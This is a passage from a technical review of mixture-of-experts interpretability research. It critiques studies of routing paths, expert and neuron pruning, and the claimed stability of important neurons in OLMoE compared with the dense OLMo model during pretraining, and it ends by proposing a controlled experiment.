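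Actual text uses far fewer paths than are possible, because the choices in neighbouring layers are strongly related. But finding 100 examples of a path that occurs once in 10 million tokens would still take a billion tokens. A careful experimenter would want to choose the path using half of those examples and test it on the other half. The published groups necessarily come from paths that recur, and Ye and colleagues don't report what share of tokens follow such paths.

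Requiring paths to match exactly makes the problem worse. Suppose two tokens with the same meaning have a 90% chance of sharing the top expert in any given layer, independently of the other layers. They would share a nine-layer path 39% of the time, a 16-layer path 19% of the time and a 48-layer path less than 1% of the time. Longer paths are more specific, but they split tokens an analyst would want to keep together. A measure of partial agreement would avoid this, but it would require another arbitrary threshold.

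### Forcing tokens onto a path

Athmaram, Rao and Ma (2026), in *What MoE Routing Controls*, tested what paths do by forcing tokens onto them. They ran a few words for a concept, such as "prayer" and "scripture", through Qwen3-30B-A3B and noted the most common top expert in each layer. While the model generated text, they added 8 to that expert's router score in each of layers 16 to 31 and let the router select the other seven as usual. As a control, they did the same with a random expert in each layer.

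Forcing a token onto a path related to format changed what the model wrote. Putting a colon from a Python type annotation onto the clock-time path in layers 8 to 39 raised the share of digits in the output from 9% to 79%. With a random path, the share was 2%.

Forcing a path related to a concept had much less effect. A religion path built from Chinese words made English religion words about seven times as likely as they were on a random path, but their total probability was still under 1%. The money path also made money words more likely, but the model didn't generate text about money any more often. Of nine concepts, only religion and money showed a strong effect.

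Athmaram and colleagues suggest that formats appear in the generated text because they reinforce themselves. For example, one digit makes another more likely. Forcing the path on only the first four generated tokens raised the share of digits to 60%, which fits this explanation.

The intervention is drastic because the added score raises the top expert's gate weight from its normal value of about 0.42 to about 0.96, so the other seven selected experts contribute almost nothing. Setting the religion experts' weight to 0.42 still made religion words 3.45 times as likely as in the unmodified model, but setting it to 0.125, an equal share among eight experts, had no effect.

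These experiments also can't show that the path works as a unit. Changing one expert in each of 16 layers could produce 16 separate effects that add up. To find out, a researcher would have to force each expert alone and check whether forcing the whole path has a larger effect than the sum of the individual effects.

### Describing, predicting or removing a behaviour

An analyst who wants to describe a model should probably start with experts, because there are few enough of them to list. Each label should allow for an expert having several jobs, and the analyst should test it on ordinary text as well as on the expert's strongest passages. Paths are better for explaining how the model treats the same word in different contexts, provided they occur often enough to check. Studying neurons is worth the effort when one expert seems to serve two behaviours and the analyst needs to tell them apart.

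Features of the residual stream are the best-supported predictors of which experts will run on new text, and Lasy and colleagues' classifiers used them with moderate success. Predicting what the model will write is harder. Forcing a path changed the format substantially but had little effect on the topic, and even a perfect prediction of the path would leave out most of what the selected experts receive and compute.

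For removing a behaviour, the level matters less than whether the removal works and what else it damages. For individual facts, the best evidence is for groups of experts. Bandarkar and colleagues found that silencing the group chosen for a question did far more damage than silencing a group chosen for another question. Removing one expert may do very little. When Athmaram and colleagues removed a single expert from the religion path at one layer, religion words became no less likely than after removing a matched control. They haven't tested removing a whole path. Removing only that path would be difficult, because blocking all its experts would also disrupt every other path that uses any of them.

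Selecting neurons is more precise than selecting whole experts, but it doesn't always give better results. Zhou and colleagues compared neuron pruning with an existing expert-pruning method. On GLM-4.7-Flash, with 75% of the routed neurons or experts kept, the average score on 11 tasks was 71.9 for neurons and 69.0 for experts. On Qwen3-30B-A3B, with half kept, it was at most 52.7 for neurons and 60.8 for experts.

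The texts used to score neurons can matter more than the choice of level. When Zhou and colleagues used texts from eleven domains to choose which half of Qwen3-30B-A3B's neurons to keep, the model solved 4% of a set of basic programming problems. When they kept the same number but used only the five domains that involve generating text, it solved 67%. Someone trying to remove one behaviour could therefore easily remove another that the texts didn't cover.

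## Comparing mixture-of-experts and dense models during pretraining

The experiments so far used finished models, so they couldn't show when experts took on their roles or whether a dense model develops differently. In *Deconstructing Pre-training*, Wang and colleagues scored the neurons of a mixture-of-experts model and a dense one at a series of checkpoints (copies of the weights saved during training). They conclude that sparsity (running only a few experts per token) makes a model settle on a stable set of important neurons early in training and distributes knowledge more widely, so that losing a few components does less harm.

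The measured differences between the mixture-of-experts and dense models are large, but it is much less clear that sparsity causes them. The two models differ in many other ways, and some of the measures automatically favour the mixture-of-experts model.

### Scoring neurons at successive checkpoints

The models are OLMoE-1B-7B and OLMo-7B, a dense model from the same laboratory, the Allen Institute for AI. Wang and colleagues followed OLMoE for 1.2 million training steps and OLMo for 600,000. Both models read about 4.2 million tokens per step, so this comes to roughly 5 trillion and 2.5 trillion tokens. At each checkpoint, the procedure is:

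1. Run the model on 906 questions from the twelve relations described earlier.
2. Score every feed-forward neuron by its log-probability gain, including the gate weight in OLMoE.
3. Score "attention neurons" in the same way. Each head's output is a weighted sum of 128 learned vectors, and each of these vectors counts as one neuron.
4. Rank the neurons by the absolute value of their scores and keep the top 1%.
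5. Compare this set, and the average score of each layer, with those at other checkpoints.

Step 4 takes the absolute value, so a neuron that strongly lowers the probability of the right answer also counts as important. If its score changes from −0.5 to +0.5, it stays in the top set and the change does not affect the measure.

### Four measures of stability

The first measure is the Jaccard overlap between the top sets $T_t$ and $T_{t+1}$ at consecutive checkpoints, which is the number of neurons in both sets divided by the number in at least one:

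$$J = \frac{|T_t \cap T_{t+1}|}{|T_t \cup T_{t+1}|}$$

Two sets of 100 neurons that share 40 contain 160 different neurons, so their Jaccard overlap is 40/160, or 25%, although 40% of the first set persists in the second. For sets of equal size, the share that persists is $2J/(1+J)$, where $J$ is the Jaccard overlap. An overlap of 44.2% therefore means that about 61% of the top set persists, and 6.1% means about 11%.

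The second measure is the concentration of gains. If $I_{i,t}$ is the score of neuron $i$ at checkpoint $t$, its gain is the rise in the absolute score since the previous checkpoint, or zero if there was no rise. The concentration is the share of all gains that goes to the 1% of neurons with the largest gains, a set written here as $G_t$:

$$\Delta_{i,t} = \max(0, |I_{i,t}| - |I_{i,t-1}|), \qquad R_t = \frac{\sum_{i \in G_t} \Delta_{i,t}}{\sum_i \Delta_{i,t}}$$

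The other two measures concern layers. The layer-profile correlation takes the list of layer scores at each checkpoint, correlates every pair of lists, and averages the results:

$$\rho_{\text{avg}} = \frac{2}{S(S-1)} \sum_{t < t'} \mathrm{Corr}(I_t, I_{t'})$$

where $S$ is the number of checkpoints. The relative variation divides the standard deviation $\sigma_\ell$ of each layer's score over the checkpoints by the size of its mean $\mu_\ell$, then averages over the $L$ layers:

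$$\sigma_{\text{rel}} = \frac{1}{L} \sum_{\ell=1}^{L} \frac{\sigma_\ell}{|\mu_\ell|}$$

OLMoE looks more stable on every measure:

| Measure | OLMoE | OLMo |
|---|---|---|
| Mean Jaccard overlap of feed-forward neurons, steps 10,000–70,000 | 22.2% | 6.3% |
| Mean Jaccard overlap of feed-forward neurons, steps 100,000–600,000 | 25.3% | 6.1% |
| Share of gains going to the top 1% | 48.9% | 26.4% |
| Layer-profile correlation, feed-forward | 0.97 | 0.54 |
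| Layer-profile correlation, attention | 0.97 | 0.49 |
| Relative variation, feed-forward | 0.37 | 5.01 |
| Relative variation, attention | 0.49 | 8.64 |

OLMoE's 44.2% can't fairly be compared with OLMo's average of 6.1%, because the OLMoE figure comes from 1.2 million steps, twice as far as OLMo's run was followed. The difference is still big over steps 100,000 to 600,000, where about 40% of OLMoE's top set persists from one checkpoint to the next, compared with 11% of OLMo's.

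### How much do the important neurons change?

Wang and colleagues describe three phases in OLMoE: "explore-refine-consolidate". The overlap rises, dips at 200,000 steps, and then climbs until the end of training. They interpret the dip as the model refining its choice of neurons.

The spacing of the checkpoints is a simpler explanation for the dip. The early checkpoints mentioned in the paper are 20,000 to 30,000 steps apart, and the later ones seem to be 100,000 apart. Any set that changes gradually will overlap less over a longer interval. The figures for OLMoE's attention neurons fit this well:

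| Checkpoints | Steps between them | Jaccard overlap | Share that persists |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70,000 and 100,000 (probably) | 30,000 | 44.9% | 62% |
| 100,000 and 200,000 | 100,000 | 33.4% | 50% |
| 100,000 and 300,000 | 200,000 | 26.7% | 42% |

The overlap in the last row is measured over twice the interval, so you'd expect it to be lower even without the refining phase that Wang and colleagues say it confirms. OLMo's overlap also peaks at 70,000 steps and then falls, perhaps for the same reason.

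The table also suggests that many neurons leave the top set and later return. If training permanently replaced half the set every 100,000 steps, only 25% would remain after 200,000 steps, rather than the 42% in the table. Some neurons may have scores close to the cutoff, so small fluctuations move them in and out of the set.

Such fluctuations could also account for part of the difference between the models. A researcher could check by splitting the questions in half and finding the top 1% of neurons for each half at the same checkpoint. If the two halves shared only 15% of these neurons in OLMo, a persistence of 11% between checkpoints would be weak evidence of change during training.

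The log-probability gain can also change which neurons are in the top set. As explained earlier, the same neuron output can get a very different score when the correct answer becomes more or less likely, so a neuron could leave the top set even if it hasn't changed.

Wang and colleagues compare OLMoE's overlap with that of random sets, which is about 0.4%. This baseline is too low for OLMoE's feed-forward neurons, because the router selects only eight of the 64 experts in each layer and the other experts' neurons score zero. If the router selects the same experts for a prompt at both checkpoints, two random sets drawn from those experts' neurons would share 8% of their members, a Jaccard overlap of about 4%. OLMoE's overlap of 25.3% is still well above this.

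Inactive experts don't complicate the comparison of attention neurons, because every attention head runs on every token in both models. At 600,000 steps, OLMo's attention overlap had fallen to 15.1%. OLMoE's rose from 33.4% at step 200,000 to 57.7% by the end. The difference in stability is therefore hard to explain as a side effect of inactive experts. It is also unclear why sparse feed-forward layers would stabilise attention.

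### Do the same neurons keep gaining?

Wang and colleagues' concentration measure picks the top-gaining neurons anew at every checkpoint, so it can't show that nearly half of all positive updates in OLMoE "continually reinforce the same top-1% neurons", as they claim. If one neuron received every gain at the first checkpoint and a different neuron received every gain at the next, the concentration would be 100% both times. To test the claim, they would need to fix the set of neurons at one checkpoint and measure its share of later gains.

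Because the formula uses absolute scores, a "gain" can also come from a neuron that hurts the model. A neuron that lowers the log-probability of the right answer by 0.2 at one checkpoint and by 0.5 at the next has a gain of 0.3.

Inactive neurons may account for the whole difference between 48.9% and 26.4%. OLMoE has 16 × 64 × 1,024 = 1,048,576 feed-forward neurons, but only 131,072 run on any given token. Its top 1% is about 10,500 neurons, which is 8% of the number that run. All of OLMo's 352,256 feed-forward neurons run on every token, so its top 1%, about 3,500 neurons, is also 1% of the number that run. It would therefore be fairer to compare the share of gains in OLMoE's top 1% with the share in roughly the top 8% of OLMo's neurons.

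The paper doesn't report this share, but we can estimate it by assuming a power law in which the top fraction $p$ of neurons accounts for a share $p^c$ of the gains. For the top 1% to account for 26.4%, $c$ must be about 0.29. The top 8% would then account for $0.08^{0.29}$, or about 48%, almost exactly OLMoE's figure.

This close match is partly luck. Different questions use different experts, so more than an eighth of OLMoE's neurons will have a nonzero score on some of the 906 questions, and the real correction should be smaller. The gains may not follow a power law either. Even so, the gap is weak evidence until someone repeats the calculation using only the neurons that ran.

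### Layer profiles

A layer-profile correlation of 0.97 can occur even if several layers change, because one dominant layer can keep the correlation high. For example, suppose the layers of a four-layer model have scores of 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 3.0 at one checkpoint and 0.3, 0.2, 0.1 and 3.0 at another. The correlation is 0.99 even though the order of the first three layers has reversed.

The relative variation has a worse problem, because dividing by the mean makes it very large when a layer's mean is near zero. A layer with scores of 0.20, 0.30 and 0.40 at three checkpoints has a standard deviation of 0.082 and a relative variation of 0.27. A layer with scores of −0.09, 0.01 and 0.11 has the same standard deviation, but its relative variation is 8.2.

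This probably matters for OLMo. Its feed-forward layers averaged 0.064 at 30,000 steps, compared with 0.270 at 600,000, so some layers may well have had means close to zero. A single layer with a relative variation of 160 would produce the reported average of 5.01 over 32 layers even if the other 31 never changed, so the median layer would be more informative.

The layer averages are easier to interpret. OLMoE's feed-forward average reached 0.298 by 100,000 steps and peaked at 0.328, while OLMo's rose irregularly for much longer. OLMo's attention scores also declined as its feed-forward scores rose. So OLMo's layers changed their contributions later in training than OLMoE's did, though the size of the difference is uncertain.

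### Masking neurons and heads

To find out whether a stable model is also robust, Wang and colleagues masked the components with the highest scores and measured how much HIT@10 fell:

| Components masked | Drop in OLMoE | Drop in OLMo |
|---|---|---|
| Top attention head | 0.06% | 16.46% |
| Top ten attention heads | 9.44% | 50.43% |
| Top 1% of feed-forward neurons | 35.47% | 96.19% |

The results for heads are the strongest evidence that OLMoE is more robust than OLMo. Masking ten heads removes 4% of OLMoE's 256 heads and only 1% of OLMo's 1,024, yet OLMoE's performance fell much less.

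For neurons, it's harder to tell which model lost more. All of OLMo's 3,500 masked neurons would have run on every token. Of OLMoE's 10,500, only about 1,300 would have run on any one token if they were spread evenly over the experts, but nearly all might have run if they were in the experts that the router selects for these questions. This is between 1% and 8% of the neurons that run in OLMoE, compared with 1% in OLMo. Measured by share, then, the test doesn't seem to be biased in OLMoE's favour, but measured by number of neurons, it could be biased either way.

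The paper doesn't report what happens when random neurons or heads are masked. OLMo's near-total failure could mean that its facts depend on a few neurons, or that the mask broke the model in general. Silencing Super Experts showed how easily a model can break in general. Measuring perplexity on ordinary text under the same masks would distinguish the two explanations.

The average drops may also cover different parts of training. Wang and colleagues report that masking ten heads did less damage to OLMoE as training went on. If they averaged over all their checkpoints, OLMoE's figure includes another 600,000 steps from late in training, when masking did the least damage. Comparing the models at matching steps would avoid this problem.

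One of their explanations conflicts with the masking results. They suggest that OLMo's attention heads become increasingly redundant, because the heads' scores decline during training. If so, masking heads should do less harm as training proceeds. But masking the top ten heads halves OLMo's performance, and the size of this drop shows no clear downward trend.

### Can knowledge be both concentrated and distributed?

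Wang and colleagues claim that updates in OLMoE concentrate on about 1% of the neurons and that its knowledge is distributed. These claims seem to conflict, because if a small core receives half of the gains, removing it would presumably be especially harmful.

The two can be compatible, because other neurons or experts may make up for the loss of a neuron with a large direct effect.

However, these experiments don't show that this happens in OLMoE. If knowledge were spread evenly over the model, we wouldn't expect it to lose 35% of its performance when it loses 1% of its neurons. It's better to say that OLMoE depends less on its top-scoring neurons than OLMo does.

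The concentration of gains is also a poor guide to how much a model depends on its top neurons. OLMo has the lower concentration, 26.4%, but masking harms it far more. Concentration alone therefore isn't evidence for a robust backbone.

### What else differs between OLMo and OLMoE

OLMo is twice as deep as OLMoE and uses about five times as many parameters per token. The total number of parameters is nearly the same in both models, at around 7 billion. The training settings differ too, according to Groeneveld, Beltagy and colleagues (2024), in *OLMo*, and Muennighoff, Soldaini and colleagues (2024), in *OLMoE*:

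| | OLMoE-1B-7B | OLMo-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Layers | 16 | 32 |
| Active parameters | 1.3 billion | about 7 billion |
| Training data | 95% filtered web pages from one dataset, DCLM-Baseline | Dolma, a broader mixture |
| Normalisation | RMSNorm with learned factors, plus normalisation inside attention | layer normalisation with no learned factors |
| Peak learning rate | 0.0004 | 0.0003 |
| Learning-rate schedule | cosine curve down to a tenth of the peak, then a short decay to zero | straight line down to a tenth of the peak |

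Normalisation is a serious rival explanation for OLMo's instability. Muennighoff and colleagues trained otherwise similar models with and without learned factors in the normalisation. The version without them had many sudden spikes in its gradients, which determine how training changes the weights. They limited the size of the gradients to prevent disruptive updates, but note that this may still harm the model because the limited gradients are no longer the true ones. Normalisation inside attention also improved stability slightly in their tests, which could help explain why OLMoE's attention neurons persist.

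*2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025) describes similar trouble in OLMo-0424, a later dense model in the series. Its gradients grew slowly over the run and spiked increasingly often. Its successor, OLMo 2, is also dense but uses RMSNorm, the same remedy as OLMoE. If OLMo 2's top neurons persisted as well as OLMoE's, that would be strong evidence against sparsity as the cause.

The learning rate, by contrast, is unlikely to explain the gap between the models. OLMoE's schedule runs for 1.2 million steps, so its learning rate at step 600,000 was still about 0.00022. OLMo's was about 0.00003, if its decay was timed to end there. OLMoE's top set therefore changed less even though its updates were larger. However, OLMoE's learning rate fell by another factor of about five between steps 600,000 and 1.2 million. This could account for some of the rise to 44.2%, because smaller updates leave more of any model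 unchanged.

Wang and colleagues acknowledge that differences in the models' training data are a potential confound. They say they control for this "where applicable", but don't describe any analysis that does so. They also say OLMoE's data has more code and mathematics. For code, the developers' figures suggest the opposite, with about 13% in Dolma and 3% in OLMoE's mixture.

Wikipedia makes up 0.14% of Dolma and 0.09% of OLMoE's mixture. If these proportions held throughout training, OLMo had trained on about 50% more Wikipedia text than OLMoE by step 600,000. This difference could matter, because *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition* (2025) reports that how much a model learns from a small, fact-rich part of its data can jump abruptly as that part's share or the model's size changes. In a controlled comparison, Muennighoff and colleagues also found that OLMoE's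 mixture produced clearly better scores than Dolma on a broad exam of academic knowledge.

So a dense model trained on OLMoE's data with OLMoE's settings might be much more stable than OLMo. With one run of each kind, we can't separate the effect of sparsity from the effects of data and settings, or from chance differences between runs. Wang and colleagues go too far when they call architecture "a decisive factor" and OLMo's changing neurons "the very mechanism" of its fragility.

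### How early routers settle

Better evidence that something stabilises early in a mixture-of-experts model comes from the router. Muennighoff and colleagues measured router saturation, which is how closely the experts selected at an earlier checkpoint match those selected at the end of training:

$$\mathrm{Saturation}(t) = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} \frac{|E_i^{(t)} \cap E_i^{(T)}|}{k}$$

Here $E_i^{(t)}$ is the set of $k$ experts selected for token $i$ at checkpoint $t$, $T$ is the final checkpoint, and $N$ is the number of tokens. If the router selects eight experts for a token at an early checkpoint and five of them are among its final eight, the saturation for that token is 62.5%. Random selection in OLMoE would give 12.5%.

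After only 1% of OLMoE's pretraining, about 20 billion tokens, saturation had reached up to 60%, depending on the layer, and after 40% it had reached up to 80%. Later layers saturated sooner, while layer 0 was much slower than the rest. The single highest-scoring expert took longer to settle than the set of eight experts.

In *FLAME-MoE*, Kang, Yu and Xiong (2025) trained seven models of different sizes with 64 experts per layer and saved ten checkpoints of each. In the largest model, most layers reached 70% saturation by the midpoint of training, and deeper layers again settled faster. This is less impressive than the OLMoE result because the run lasted only 23 billion tokens. Saturation is 100% at the final checkpoint by definition, so a checkpoint halfway through a short run is bound to be fairly similar to the final one. OLMoE's router at 20 billion tokens already resembled one trained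 on 250 times as much text.

Early saturation isn't always good, because a router that sent every token to the same eight experts would have 100% saturation from the start. Muennighoff and colleagues saw something close to this when they trained a model without the load-balancing loss. Its first layer initially sent all tokens to one expert, then began using a second, and most of the others stayed largely unused.

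Experts can also keep learning after routing has settled, with an expert's neurons changing completely while it processes the same tokens. In OLMoE, most of the top neurons still changed between checkpoints after step 100,000, when most routing choices had already stabilised. This comparison is rough because the two studies behind it used different text. The model became able to answer multiple-choice questions only at around a trillion tokens, long after routing had begun to stabilise.

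Kang and colleagues also report that experts increasingly specialise in particular tokens. They chose the two most specialised tokens for each expert at the end of training, then measured how often the router had sent those tokens to that expert earlier. This method would produce an upward trend even if routing only fluctuated, because they picked the tokens that happened to be highest at the end. Choosing the tokens at an early checkpoint and following them forwards would fix this, but choosing them on one half of the text and measuring on the other would not.

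Their measure of co-activation, how often pairs of experts run on the same token, doesn't depend on such a choice of tokens. In the last layer of their largest model, the highest co-activation between two experts rose from 0.51 at 10% of training to 0.70 at the end. Co-activation kept changing after most routing choices had settled.

### Better-matched comparisons of learning

Muennighoff and colleagues also trained a much more closely matched pair of models for 130 billion tokens, with the same data and settings. The dense model had 1.3 billion parameters. The mixture-of-experts model had 6.9 billion, of which 1.3 billion were active for each token. Each of its layers had 64 experts with 1,024 neurons each. Eight experts ran per token, for a total of 8,192 neurons, the same number as in each feed-forward layer of the dense model.

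The mixture-of-experts model reached the dense model's final performance after about a third of the tokens. It processed fewer tokens per second, so this took about half the dense model's training time rather than a third. Mixture-of-experts models can therefore learn faster for a given amount of computation, but these tests didn't show whether their important neurons were more stable or their facts harder to remove.

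Kang and colleagues compared seven mixture-of-experts models with dense models trained in the same codebase with the same amount of compute. They report average accuracy gains of 1.8 to 3.4 percentage points, although their table shows a gain of 0.7 points for the smallest model. The tasks mostly test school science and common sense. The paired models differed in size and in the number of training tokens.

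*Understanding the Mixture-of-Experts with Nadaraya-Watson Kernel* (2025) trained small dense and mixture-of-experts models with 125 million active parameters on books. The dense model's loss fell faster at first but levelled off higher than the mixture-of-experts models' loss. This doesn't contradict early consolidation, since a model can settle on its important neurons before it has learned much, so early stability and early learning need to be measured separately.

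For memorisation, matching models by total parameters may be more relevant than matching them by active parameters. *Mixture of Parrots* (2024) included Wikipedia in its models' training data and tested them on questions about world knowledge. On such memory-intensive tasks, mixture-of-experts models did as well as dense models with the same total parameters, but they did worse on reasoning. By this standard, OLMo and OLMoE are reasonably matched in size, despite having different numbers of active parameters. But this result is about how much a trained model remembers, not how stably it learned it or how many neurons it needs to recall a fact.

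### An experiment that would decide the matter

Muennighoff and colleagues' matched pair is a good starting point. To separate the possible causes, a researcher would train four models with the same depth, width, data order and learning-rate schedule:

| Model | Feed-forward neurons per layer | Neurons that run per token | Normalisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mixture-of-experts | 65,536 | 8,192 | RMSNorm |
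| Small dense | 8,192 | 8,192 | RMSNorm |
| Small dense, OLMo's normalisation | 8,192 | 8,192 | no learned factors |
| Large dense | 65,536 | 65,536 | RMSNorm |

Each model would need at least three runs from different random starting weights. At the standard estimate of six operations per active parameter per token, twelve runs of 130 billion tokens would take about $2.5 \times 10^{22}$ operations. That is less than the $3 \times 10^{22}$ that Muennighoff and colleagues estimate for OLMoE, so the experiment is expensive but feasible for a laboratory that trains such models.

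The training text should include invented facts, such as the birthplaces of fictional people, each repeated a known number of times during a known stage of training. The researcher would then know when a model could first have learned a fact, and could test the model on it using wordings that never appeared in the training text.

The analysis would go as follows:

1. Save checkpoints at equal intervals, with extra ones near the start, and use the same steps for every model.
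2. Find the top neurons separately on two halves of the questions, to measure how much the sets differ without any training in between.
3. Measure how many top neurons persist, counting only those that ran at both checkpoints. Report changes in routing separately.
4. Fix a top set at one checkpoint and measure its share of the gains at all later ones.
5. Mask the top neurons and equally many random ones, matching the number that actually run on each token. Test both the facts and ordinary text.

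If sparsity makes neurons more stable, then in every run the mixture-of-experts model should keep more of its top neurons than both dense models with RMSNorm. If it keeps no more than the large dense model, the benefit probably comes from having more parameters. If the small dense model becomes unstable only with OLMo's normalisation, much of the original difference probably had nothing to do with experts.

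At OLMoE's batch size, 130 billion tokens is only about 31,000 steps, so these runs would test the claim of early consolidation but would not show what happens over the next million steps. To study those later steps, the researcher could continue one run each of the mixture-of-experts model and the small dense model.
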